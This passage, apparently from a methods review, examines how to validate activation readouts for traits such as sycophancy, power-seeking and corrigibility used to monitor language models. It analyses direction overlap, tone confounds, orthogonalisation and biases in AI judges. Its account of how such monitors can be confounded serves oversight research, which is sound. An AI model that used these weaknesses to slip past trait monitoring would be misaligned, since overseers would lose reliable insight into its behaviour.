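For changes of 1 and 0.6, a is 1 and b is 0, which is correct. The method assumes that both directions are right and that the activations moved only along them. It also magnifies random error. If activations are equally noisy in every dimension, the errors in a and b are 1/√(1 − c²) times as large as the errors in the scores, where c is the cosine between the directions. This factor is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 and 3.2 for 0.95, so nearly parallel directions are hard to separate in practice.

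A low cosine does not guarantee that two scores are independent, because the scores also depend on which activations the auditor reads. Their correlation across a set of texts is

r = v₁ᵀΣv₂ / √(v₁ᵀΣv₁ × v₂ᵀΣv₂)

where Σ records how the activations vary across those texts. This equals the cosine when activations vary equally in every direction, which they rarely do. If agreeable conversations also tend to be sycophantic, even perpendicular directions can give correlated scores.

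### One broad factor behind many traits

Many traits have a good end and a bad end, so their directions may all contain some general difference between positive and negative tone. The clearest measurement of this comes from emotions, not character traits. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main component of their 171 emotion directions accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along this component correlated at 0.81 with ratings of pleasantness, which psychologists call valence. The second component accounted for 15% of the variance and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of intensity.

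A 26% share of the variance matters more when many scores move together. Suppose each emotion's score has a variance of 1, of which a common valence factor supplies 0.26 and something specific to that emotion supplies 0.74. If an auditor averages the scores for ten pleasant emotions, the common part stays at 0.26, while the specific parts partly cancel and shrink to 0.74/10 = 0.074. Valence then makes up 0.26/0.334, or 78%, of the variance in the average. Ten scores that rise together may therefore reflect one change in tone.

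Sofroniew and colleagues found this structure unsurprising and expected that a simple numerical representation of their stories, or even of the emotion words alone, might show something similar. The factor probably comes from language in general, so trait directions are likely to contain it too.

Geng and colleagues found a comparable pattern in their 385 trait directions, where two components accounted for 59% of the variance. The second arranged traits by warmth and pleasantness. Together, the two resembled the social and intellectual axes that psychologists found in 1968 in people's judgments of trait words.

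The traits that safety auditors care about also divide into good and bad. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares directions for seven traits in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction) had positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. Ignoring sign, the average cosine between traits ranged from 0.24 in Qwen 2.5 7B to 0.42 in Gemma 2 9B, and the largest for any pair was 0.66. The bad traits were not always similar to one another, since their average cosine with one another in Qwen was only 0.007.

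Such overlap can make a change during training look simpler than it is. When Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned, one component accounted for 84.6% of the variation in how the seven scores moved. But random movement of the same size would have given 68.1%, and correcting for the overlap between directions reduced the observed figure to 67.2%. In Mistral 7B, the same correction reduced the figure only from 94.4% to 90.3%, so the scores moved together for some reason other than overlapping directions.

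A broad factor can also make a measure look valid when it isn't. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) tests models that answer questionnaires as simulated people with assigned Big Five profiles. Their scores on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination each correlated in the expected direction with the trait that psychologists most associate with it. But a model could produce the same correlations by giving desirable answers whenever the simulated person had desirable traits. The study calls this an "evaluative halo" and acknowledges that its comparison of whole profiles has little power to rule it out, because the correlations found in humans follow nearly the same pattern that a halo would produce.

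An auditor could check how much a trait direction depends on tone by adapting a method from *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025). That study builds a valence axis from a model's activations on 80 emotionally loaded words, projects one set of texts onto both this axis and an axis for the model's judgments, and correlates the two sets of scores. The auditor could replace the judgment axis with a sycophancy direction. A high correlation would be a warning, but it would not show whether tone was a confound or a real part of sycophancy in those texts.

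### Do separate traits have separate directions?

Studies disagree about how much personality traits overlap. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compares three lists of traits in three families of models. The lists from the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular test that sorts people along four axes, both gave nearly perpendicular directions, with an effective rank of 97% to 99%. The third list, which had no psychological theory behind it, gave correlated directions and an effective rank of 85%.

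Effective rank measures how many separate directions a set really contains. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) defines it from the set's singular values σᵢ, which record how much of the set lies along each of its main components:

effective rank = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

For K directions of length 1, this works out as

effective rank / K = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)m)

where m is the average squared cosine between two different directions. On this definition, a high percentage can hide a serious overlap. If five directions are perpendicular except for one pair with a cosine of 0.6, m is 0.036 and the effective rank is still 87%. With ten directions and one such pair, it is 93%. An auditor interested in that pair would learn little from either figure. The seven safety traits overlapped far more, since an average cosine of 0.42 means an effective rank of at most 48%.

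Other studies also found little overlap. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* used regression to find directions for the Big Five traits, and these were approximately perpendicular. *Personality Latents* (2026) found a similar result for the four MBTI axes, whose directions had an average absolute cosine of 0.105. But the MBTI directions came from a compressed representation of people's own writing and predicted the axes only moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.644 to 0.741.

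*PERSONA* describes its Big Five directions as approximately perpendicular, but there are exceptions. The directions for "nervous" and "careless", which belong to different traits, had a cosine of 0.601. The study suggests that text about anxious people often also describes them as inattentive.

Bhandari and colleagues found larger overlaps in their earlier work on choosing layers, with a cosine of 0.682 between openness and extraversion and −0.554 between agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) then tested whether steering one trait affected the others. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards and away from each trait while it answered neutral questions, and an AI judge rated all five traits from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in ratings between steering towards a trait and steering away from it, for the original trait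 directions and for directions made fully perpendicular to each other.

| Steered trait | Own change | Largest other change | Own change, perpendicular | Largest other change, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
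| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

With the original directions, steering for openness changed neuroticism more than it changed openness. This leakage into other traits mostly followed the division between good and bad traits, but with the perpendicular directions, steering for conscientiousness lowered extraversion by 1.1 points. Some of the leakage may also come from the judge, whose ratings of different traits could share the same errors.

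*PERSONA* gives a much lower estimate of how much steering for agreeableness also changes extraversion. The study steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be outgoing at a fixed strength and varied how strongly it also steered for compassion. On a scale of 0 to 100, agreeableness changed by 5.3 points per unit of compassion steering and extraversion by 0.6, about a ninth as much. In Llama, even after the directions were made perpendicular, steering for agreeableness changed extraversion by 2.4 points and agreeableness by 3.7, about two-thirds as much.

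The *PERSONA* test may have missed some leakage. Agreeableness started at 91 and extraversion at 85, so neither had much room to rise. *PERSONA* calls the effect on extraversion statistically insignificant, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.4 to 0.8, excludes zero. The test also covered only this pair, not "nervous" and "careless", which overlapped much more.

### Methods, trait lists or models?

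*Persona Trait Independence* found that how much traits overlapped depended mainly on which traits were on the list and less on the model. Psychologists developed the Big Five by grouping large numbers of trait words into a few broad factors that are fairly distinct. A safety auditor's list, which might include sycophancy, deception and power-seeking, has not been developed this way. Low overlap among the Big Five is therefore weak evidence that the auditor's traits will be easy to separate.

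But the list cannot explain why Big Five directions were nearly perpendicular in some studies and overlapped strongly in others. The method probably explains part of this difference. Suppose that activations have three features: positive tone, something specific to openness and something specific to extraversion. The differences between average activations are

openness = (3, 2, 0) and extraversion = (3, 0, 2)

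and their cosine is 9/13, or 0.69. Now suppose that tone varies widely among texts of the same kind, with a variance of 9, while the other two features have variances of 1. Dividing each entry by its variance, as in the formula that Sadeghi and Becker tested for reading and steering, gives

openness = (0.33, 2, 0) and extraversion = (0.33, 0, 2)

with a cosine of only 0.03. The same activations can therefore produce either strongly overlapping or nearly perpendicular directions. Linear regression makes a similar adjustment, which may be one reason why it found so little overlap. For the scores, the difference is just as large. Among texts of the same kind, scores from the plain differences would correlate at 0.95, while scores from the adjusted directions would correlate at 0.2.

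The examples used to find trait directions can also make those directions overlap. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, asked models whether statements described them and trained probes on the activations for their "Yes" or "No" answers. These probes were perfectly accurate in every case, while probes trained on the statements themselves were perfect in only 0.60% of cases. Blas and colleagues attribute the difference to the meanings of "Yes" and "No". Directions for several traits built from such answers could overlap just because they all contain the difference between yes and no.

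Something similar may have happened in Zai, Wang and colleagues' (2026) *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, which uses eight styles of thinking from Carl Jung's theory instead of the Big Five. The researchers built a direction for each style by comparing the ten highest-scoring fictional characters with the ten lowest. They also built directions for pairs of styles, and checked how much of each pair's direction they could reconstruct from two single styles. With two unrelated styles, the leftover part averaged 0.77 in length in Llama and Qwen models and 0.38 in Gemma, compared with 1.00 for a random direction, so even unrelated styles had overlapping directions. Some characters, such as Aladdin, scored highly on most styles, and a character who appears in the top ten for several styles would make those styles' directions more alike.

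Low overlap can be misleading too, because noise makes directions look more independent than they are. Suppose two traits have a true cosine of 0.6. If each estimated direction has a cosine of 0.5 with its own true direction, and the errors are unrelated, the measured cosine between the traits will be about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. The small cosines in *Personality Latents* may partly reflect this, since its probes were only moderately accurate.

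Overlap also varies by model. The seven safety traits overlapped nearly twice as much in Gemma as in Qwen, and Zai and colleagues also found more overlap in Gemma than in their other two models. To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to use both averaging and regression to build directions for a psychological list of traits and an auditor's list, using the same activations from several models.

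### Making the directions perpendicular

One response to overlap is orthogonalisation, which changes the directions so that they are at right angles. The simplest version keeps the first direction and removes its component from the second:

v₂′ = v₂ − (v₁·v₂)v₁

For the two directions at the start of this section, this gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1. A change along v₁ alone no longer affects the sycophancy score. The order matters because only the second direction changes, and v₂′ has a cosine of 0.8 with the original v₂. A symmetric version turns both directions by the same amount, here about 18 degrees, so each has a cosine of 0.95 with its original.

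An auditor still has to justify using the symmetric version, because if v₁ and v₂ were already accurate, neither new direction points exactly along its trait. And as the correlation formula shows, perpendicular directions still give correlated scores when the activations vary together along them.

In steering experiments, removing the overlap between trait directions has often had little effect on behaviour. *Persona Trait Independence* found that orthogonalisation removed the overlap but changed behaviour negligibly. A small effect is unsurprising when the directions are already nearly perpendicular, because orthogonalisation barely changes them. But it also failed to separate traits in Llama, where the overlap had been large. In the table, the largest change in a trait other than the one being steered was often almost as large as before, although every cosine between the directions was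 close to zero.

Later layers could explain this, because they can associate traits even if the traits' directions are perpendicular at an earlier layer. Pushing the model towards openness may lead it to write enthusiastically about trying new things, and a reader will then rate it as more extraverted and less neurotic.

Removing the overlap can also weaken steering and may make the text less fluent. In their earlier paper, Bhandari and colleagues reported that strict orthogonality substantially weakened steering. In the later one, the symmetric method largely preserved steering strength, but the fluency rating for high openness fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 out of 5. With a different correction, the rating for high extraversion fell from 4.9 to 3.8. The original ratings came from the earlier study, so some of the drop may reflect other differences between the experiments. Bhandari and colleagues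 think the directions shared components that are needed for expressive writing.

The version that depends on order did worst. Steering Llama towards extraversion lowered that trait by 3.1 points, and steering it towards conscientiousness lowered that trait by 3.0. At least one direction pointed exactly backwards. The numerical routine may have flipped its sign, in which case some of the poor result came from the software rather than from removing the overlap.

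*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a method for steering several traits together. It trains each new direction on activations that already include the changes from earlier ones, so the direction can adapt to them. Without this step, the method succeeded much less often at producing several traits together. This supports the view that traits interfere with one another, but it does not show that the adapted directions would be better for reading a trait in an unsteered model.

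### Some overlap may be real

Some personality traits are correlated in people. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of −0.44 between extraversion and neuroticism and 0.39 between conscientiousness and extraversion in the questionnaire answers of 94 people. If models represent people accurately, readouts for these traits should also be correlated when the models play a realistic range of characters, and removing all overlap between the readouts would make them less accurate.

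Human correlations are a useful baseline, but they do not show that all the overlap between traits in models is real. In people, someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average is typically about 0.44 standard deviations less neurotic. Steering Llama towards extraversion lowered its neuroticism by 3.1 points and raised its extraversion by 3.0. Points and standard deviations are not strictly comparable, but the link looks considerably stronger in Llama than in people. Questionnaires can also exaggerate the human correlations, because people who want to look good may describe themselves favourably on every trait.

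Correlations between traits in models can differ from those in people in pattern as well as strength. One psychological theory groups the Big Five into two broader factors: stability, which combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, and plasticity, which combines extraversion and openness. When Blas and colleagues steered 14 models, the correlations between traits matched this grouping in only 46.15% of cases. They suggest that models may represent personality differently from people, although the correlations could also reflect side effects of steering that would not appear in ordinary use.

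For traits such as sycophancy in a chatbot, there may be no human baseline. An auditor can instead look for replies that show one trait without a related one. For example, the auditor can compare a warm reply that firmly corrects a user's mistake, which is agreeable but not sycophantic, with a curt reply that endorses the mistake, which is sycophantic but not especially agreeable. If the sycophancy readout is higher for the curt reply and the agreeableness readout is higher for the warm one, the readouts can distinguish the two traits, even if their scores are correlated in everyday conversations.

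### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a general way to test whether measurements distinguish between traits. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and calculate the correlation between every pair of scores. The resulting table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix, shows whether scores agree because they concern the same trait or because they come from the same method.

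Suppose an auditor measures sycophancy and agreeableness in 100 conversations, once with activation readouts and once with ratings from people who do not know the readout scores. The invented correlations might be

| | Readout: sycophancy | Readout: agreeableness | Rating: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout: agreeableness | 0.75 | | |
| Rating: sycophancy | 0.50 | 0.35 | |
| Rating: agreeableness | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

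The two methods' scores correlate moderately for sycophancy (0.50) and agreeableness (0.55), so the readouts pass the test of convergent validity. These correlations are also higher than those between different traits measured by different methods (0.35 and 0.40). An auditor who saw only these four values from the table might conclude that the readouts work.

The sycophancy readout correlates more strongly with the agreeableness readout (0.75) than with people's ratings of sycophancy. People's ratings of the two traits correlate only weakly (0.30), so the readouts probably both respond to something else, such as warm language.

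Unreliable ratings could explain part of the gap, because random error lowers correlations. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without this error. If the readouts have a reliability of 0.9 and the ratings 0.5, the correlation between the sycophancy readout and the sycophancy ratings rises from 0.50 to 0.50/√(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.75. The correlation between the readouts rises from 0.75 to 0.75/0.9 = 0.83. The readouts still fail, but the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.08.

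Low correlations between different traits are not enough to show that a tool can tell them apart, either. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, two tools agreed poorly about the same trait, and their scores for different traits were about as weakly related. The paper notes that neither tool systematically confused one trait with another, but two sets of random numbers would also be weakly correlated. Discriminant validity (low correlations between different traits) therefore means little without convergent validity (agreement about the same trait).

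The matrix needs methods that differ in substance. *ActTraitBench* compared people's questionnaire answers with their decisions in short scenarios. For each of the Big Five, scores from the two methods correlated at 0.38 to 0.56, more strongly than scores for different traits did. However, Yang and colleagues had rewritten or replaced scenarios that did not correlate with the matching questionnaire scores, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. Some correlations between different traits resembled those in the questionnaires alone, which supports the view that part of the overlap between traits is real.

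*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* applies the same test to simulated users. Four models played 75 well-known characters and public figures, working from five kinds of description. The researchers measured six narrow traits using a questionnaire, choices in set situations, and open answers scored by an AI judge. Sixty-eight percent of the tests passed all three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the comparisons made in the example above. For personas drawn from real chatbot conversations, the figure was 75% in one dataset and 63% in another.

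The failures were concentrated in a few traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test in all three datasets. For the well-known characters, measurements of creative imagination by different methods often correlated less strongly with each other than with measurements of other traits. They correlated more strongly with each other in only 33% of tests when the other trait was measured by a different method, and in only 18% when it was measured by the same method. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the weakest traits in the other two datasets. They are also the only two of the six that belong to the same Big Five trait, so the test worked worst where the traits were most alike. The researchers attribute creative imagination's failures partly to the methods, but its real similarity to curiosity may also have contributed.

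All three methods in the study scored a model's answers, not its activations. Each persona's answers came from one model, so some of the agreement between methods could reflect that model's usual way of responding.

Geng and colleagues came closer to such a test on activations by comparing directions built from different pairs of characters. But most of their 385 traits have little to do with one another, so the low typical correlation between different traits is weak evidence about closely related ones such as sycophancy and agreeableness. Using different characters is also a smaller change than using a different method. When Kocielnik and colleagues changed the method, their directions for a single trait, risk-taking, had different effects.

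## When the labels come from an AI judge

When researchers check a trait readout against a second method, they usually have an AI judge score the same responses. But the judge is often not independent of the readout, because it helped choose the responses that define the trait direction.

The persona-vectors procedure uses GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for both jobs, and many later studies kept it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used it first to select responses and then to measure how much the resulting directions changed a model's behaviour. Izawa and colleagues also scored their steering results with it, as did *PERSONA*. A bias in GPT-4.1-mini could therefore affect much of the literature in the same way.

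An AI judge can be used even earlier. Geng and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to decide which scales described a disposition, then to approve the scenarios the model would respond to, before using it to filter the responses.

### How a filter can add a confound

A biased filter can create a confound that the original responses did not have. In the toy case from earlier, an activation has two numbers, one for flattery and one for length in hundreds of tokens. Suppose that sycophantic and candid prompts both produce answers of 200 and 600 tokens equally often, so length is not a confound. The judge should score flattery alone, but it also rewards length:

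judge score = 10 × flattery + 5 × length

The researcher keeps sycophantic answers that score above 50 and candid answers that score below 50.

| Prompt | Activation | Judge score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | (3, 2) | 40 | No |
| Sycophantic | (3, 6) | 60 | Yes |
| Sycophantic | (5, 2) | 60 | Yes |
| Sycophantic | (5, 6) | 80 | Yes |
| Candid | (1, 2) | 20 | Yes |
| Candid | (1, 6) | 40 | Yes |
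| Candid | (3, 2) | 40 | Yes |
| Candid | (3, 6) | 60 | No |

Without the filter, the direction would have been (4, 4) − (2, 4) = (2, 0), which is flattery alone. With it, the direction is

v = (4.33, 4.67) − (1.67, 3.33) = (2.67, 1.33)

The filter removed a short answer from one side and a long answer from the other, so the readout now responds to length.

The same judge then scores new answers to validate the readout. The readout and the judge both give flattery twice the weight of length, so their scores correlate perfectly. If flattery and length vary independently and by equal amounts, the unfiltered direction, which measures flattery correctly, correlates with the judge at only 0.89. A researcher who chose between the two directions by their agreement with the judge would pick the worse one. The correlation is perfect because of the numbers in this example, but any consistent bias that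 enters both steps will make the readout and the judge agree more.

### Agreement through length alone

A judge that had no part in building the direction can still share a bias with it. Suppose that a readout correlates with length at 0.6, a judge's scores correlate with length at 0.5, and the two have nothing else in common. In standard units,

readout = 0.6 × length + 0.80 × a

judge = 0.5 × length + 0.87 × b

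where a and b are unrelated to length and to each other. The correlation between readout and judge is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. In a sample of 200 responses, chance alone would produce a correlation that large less than once in ten thousand tries. A significance test would therefore support the readout, even though neither score need contain any information about the trait.

If the researcher has recorded length, a partial correlation can remove its contribution. For an observed correlation of 0.50, this gives

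(0.50 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (0.80 × 0.87) = 0.29

so some agreement remains that length does not explain.

The best measurements of how answer length affects AI judges' ratings come from a study of written answers, not activations. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had each of 25 models answer 20 everyday prompts five times, for 2,500 responses. Three AI judges rated the responses on responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. To limit favouritism, no judge rated models from its own developer.

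Across the 25 models, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with average word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Some correlation is expected because verbosity partly means length, but the judges' ratings reflected little besides length. A readout that correlated with word count at 0.6, and was related to the ratings only through word count, would correlate with the judges' ratings at 0.52 and with people's at 0.26.

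Other shared biases are harder to remove because nobody knows how to count them. Contreras also asked the models to describe their own behaviour. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, the models' descriptions correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's ratings at only 0.18. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation with the judges' ratings to 0.67. Contreras suggests that models and judges may have learned a similar standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

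The evidence for this explanation is limited. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was significant only before correction for testing five traits, and a self-description is not an activation readout. But researchers build trait directions from a model's own performance of a trait, which could reflect the same standard. If so, a readout and a judge would agree because they share that standard, and no adjustment for length could reveal this.

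### When an unreliable judge hides a real relation

The opposite error is also possible, because random error lowers a correlation (attenuation):

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of readout × reliability of judge)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the readout and 0.4 for the judge, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.48. An auditor might then reject a good readout because the judge's labels are unreliable.

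In the 25-model study, scores from any two judges correlated at 0.83 on average for guardedness, but at only 0.32 for deference. If we treat these figures as the reliability of a single judge, even a perfect readout could correlate with that judge's scores at no more than √0.83 = 0.91 for guardedness and √0.32 = 0.57 for deference. Averaging the scores of three judges would raise the limit for deference to about 0.77.

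Correcting for attenuation, as in the multitrait-multimethod example, works only if the errors in the two scores are unrelated. The correction would raise the correlation of 0.30 that came entirely from length to 0.30/√(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.50, making a false result look stronger. When judges share a bias, their agreement also overstates their reliability, because the formula treats the bias as part of the trait.

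### How closely judges agree with people

In the 25-model study, the correlation between the judges' and people's ratings of single responses ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. The table shows agreement for all five traits. The first three columns use the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls when their scores differ in either level or order. The last column is an ordinary correlation between each model's average ratings.

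| Trait | People with one another | Judges with one another | People with judges, single responses | People with judges, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Guardedness is probably the easiest trait to judge because refusals and warnings are visible in the text. Deference is harder because it depends on what the model could reasonably have said instead, and people disagree about when an assistant should offer its own opinion. Sycophancy is also harder to judge. Praise for a short story is sycophantic only if the story doesn't deserve it, so the judge has to assess both the story and the reply correctly.

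People also disagreed with one another, which limits how well any judge could match them. A rough correction for this noise raises the correlation for single responses from 0.14 to 0.31 for deference and from 0.60 to 0.91 for guardedness. Noise in the human ratings therefore explains some of the disagreement between the judge and people, but not the gap between the two traits.

Agreement was higher when scores were averaged by model because random errors partly cancel in an average. This helps an auditor rank models but not monitor single conversations. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, either. If a judge overrates long answers, a model that always writes long answers will have an inflated average however many of its responses the judge scores.

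*PERSONA* reports much closer agreement on the Big Five traits. Three human experts and two AI judges rated 200 responses, 20 for each end of each trait, without knowing how the researchers had steered the model. Scores from both judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an average correlation of 0.91 with the experts' average across the traits, and no trait fell below 0.87. The average score on a five-point scale was 3.28 for each judge and 3.29 for the experts.

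These responses were easier to tell apart than ordinary ones because they came from four steering strengths, ranging from pushing against a trait to pushing strongly towards it. In another test in the same study, those strengths moved the average score for carelessness from 0.7 to 96.2 out of 100. But the judges also matched the experts closely on self-interest, which moved only from 4.8 to 20.8 in that test, so the range of scores cannot fully explain the agreement. The raters' expertise may also have helped. With only 20 responses per trait, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.78 to 0.96, even if the responses are independent.

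The effect of range also appears when Nagao and colleagues compare two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini, on dialogues written to express different personalities. For single dialogues, the judges' scores correlated at 0.90 on neuroticism but only 0.50 on agreeableness. Yet their average scores for each set of prompts differed by about the same small amount on both traits, typically 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The correlation on agreeableness was probably low because most of the dialogues were fairly agreeable, so the judges had only small differences to rank.

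### What happens when the middle is missing

Filters discard middling responses, and so do some validation studies. Suppose that a judge's scores correlate at 0.50 with those of a group of people over all responses, and that both sets of scores are normally distributed. If a researcher validates the judge only on the quarters it scored highest and lowest, the correlation rises to about 0.62. With only the top and bottom tenths, it rises to about 0.72. The correlation rises because the researcher has removed the responses on which the judge was most likely to be wrong, not because the judge has improved.

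Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked their judge on pairs of answers, one it had scored below 20 and one above 70. For evil, people agreed with the judge on 93% to 97% of the pairs. This is good evidence that the judge recognises clear cases, but little evidence that it scores answers accurately around 45. An auditor who monitors a deployed chatbot will probably see many more of these mid-range answers.

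Geng and colleagues tested harder cases. Their 100 responses, drawn from ten scales, included some that the judge had placed in the middle or at the wrong end. Four annotators saw only the scenario, the response and the names of the two ends, and could answer "hard to say". The annotators agreed with one another on 76% of responses, and the judge agreed with them on 73%. The two studies used different tasks and traits, so their figures are not directly comparable, but some of the gap between 73% and the figures above 90% is probably due to the harder cases.

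### The defence of judges

A judge that agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another is good enough for some purposes. The main argument for using one is that it can score far more responses than people can. Geng and colleagues needed scores for about 120,000 responses for each kind of prompt they compared, while the 151 people in the 25-model study rated 300. Another argument is consistency, since the judges in that study agreed with one another more closely than people did on every trait.

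The judge also doesn't need to be as precise when it is used as a coarse filter as when its exact score is used. Of the responses Geng and colleagues' filter kept, people saw the intended trait in 79%, found 15% unclear and saw the opposite in 6%. If these count as 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.79 − 0.06 = 0.73. If the errors were random, each side's average would keep 73% of its strength, and the direction between them would be shorter but point the same way. Since a readout divides by the direction's length, its scores would barely change. A consistent error, like the preference for length in the toy case, would change where the direction points.

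Geng and colleagues tested how much the filter matters by rebuilding their directions with stricter cut-offs, and with only the 10, 20 or 30 most extreme responses at each end. For the 112 traits that had enough responses under every rule, the correlation with the human ratings stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, so the exact cut-off hardly mattered.

However, all the versions used responses that had already passed the original filter, and the same judge ranked them. If the judge had excluded an unusual but genuine form of a trait, no stricter rule could have brought it back. The researchers had not saved activations for the rejected responses, so they could not test a looser filter.

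Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran a more demanding test by replacing the judge. They repeated their extraction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another company, as both filter and scorer. For all four of their traits, the new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the original. Changing the kind of text had a much larger effect. Even with the same judge, directions for evil built from character descriptions, dialogues and stories had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another.

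For evil, the match between judges was lowest for dialogues, at 0.93, compared with 0.99 for descriptions. This may be because only 14% of dialogue pairs passed the original filter, against 72% of description pairs, and a judge that rejects most of the material has more influence over what remains.

The judge seems to have mattered more when it scored the results. Of the directions from the three kinds of text, the dialogue direction had the smallest average steering effect when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and the largest when DeepSeek was. Individual scores varied widely, so the reversal could be noise, and the DeepSeek version also used slightly different directions. Still, changing the judge can change conclusions about how well a direction works even when the direction itself stays stable.

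Judges from different companies can also agree and still be wrong in the same way. *PERSONA* compared judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their average scores under each steering condition usually differed by less than two points out of 100. Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual responses, and three models trained on similar text could all mistake warmth for sycophancy.

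A different problem arises when the judge is one of the models under test. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to score both Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b itself. To check its scoring, they had it and GPT-4.1-mini score the same steered responses from a third model, and the two sets of scores followed similar curves as steering grew stronger. This supports using gpt-oss-20b to judge other models. But the check deliberately excluded gpt-oss-20b's own responses, so it does not show whether the model scores them too favourably. Such a bias would affect the comparison between the two audited models.

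### What human labels can and cannot repair

A sample of human ratings can correct a judge's average. Suppose a judge gives 10,000 conversations an average sycophancy score of 60. On a random sample of 200 of them, the judge's average is 58 and the human raters' average is 50. Subtracting the difference of 8 gives a better estimate for the whole set, 52. This doesn't fix individual scores, because the judge may be 20 points too high on one conversation and 4 too low on another. The same correction may also be wrong for another model. If the judge scores long answers too high, a model that writes shorter answers will need a smaller correction.

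Human labels can also expose a bias, if the researcher looks for it. Kishore simulated ratings of learners' messages in which the artificial judges favour length by design. The judges' combined score correlated with the human average at 0.88, well above the usual benchmark of 0.70, and the two averages differed by only 0.01. Neither figure revealed the bias, which appeared when Kishore compared the gap between the judges' scores and people's with the length of each message. The judges gave an extra 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of length.

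Subtracting 0.23 points per standard deviation would remove this bias. It would keep the credit that people also gave for length, which is right here because a polite request often needs more words. Since Kishore chose the bias, its size is not evidence about real judges. The example shows only that a biased judge can pass the usual tests of reliability and agreement. This bias was also easy to measure, because length is simple to count. If the judges had favoured a certain kind of confident tone, Kishore would have needed to suspect this and find a way to measure it.

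Correcting the judge's scores does not fix a direction that its filter has skewed. In the toy case, human ratings of the six answers that passed would show that flattery had been scored wrongly, but the long answers would still outnumber the short ones on the sycophantic side. The researcher would have to restore the two rejected answers and compute the direction again. Human labels are therefore most useful when they cover a random sample of everything the model wrote, including the answers the judge discarded.

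Human raters can also make the same mistake as an AI judge. Someone who reads a warm reply may call it sycophantic without checking whether the praise is accurate. Adding raters would make the average rating steadier, but would not remove an error that most of them make. For sycophancy, an expert's independent assessment of the user's work would help more than another opinion of the reply's tone.

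Geng and colleagues came closest to a test that did not depend on the judge's scores. They read the model's activations as it processed quotations from 256 fictional characters whom they had not used to build the directions. They then compared each character's profile of 385 traits with ratings from people who knew the character. The correlation was positive for about 95% of the characters, with a median of 0.33. The judge had still filtered the responses used to build the directions, but it could not inflate this agreement by scoring both sides.

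The correlation is modest, partly because the readout tracked how characters talk rather than what they are like. It scored Aladdin as studious and disciplined because of his clever lines, while people who knew the story rated him as a spontaneous goof-off. An AI judge given only the same lines might well have rated him as the readout did.

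## Which checks an audit should require

A readout can give stable scores, agree with an AI judge and steer a model as expected, yet still be confounded, so an auditor has to test for each fault separately. Few of these tests have an accepted pass mark, so the auditor has to choose one and write it down before seeing any scores. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows the problem with leaving the mark unstated, in a review of Anthropic's latest system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Mowshowitz objects that scores for biological risk rose but that it was unclear what score would have crossed the next threshold.

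### Decisions to make before scoring

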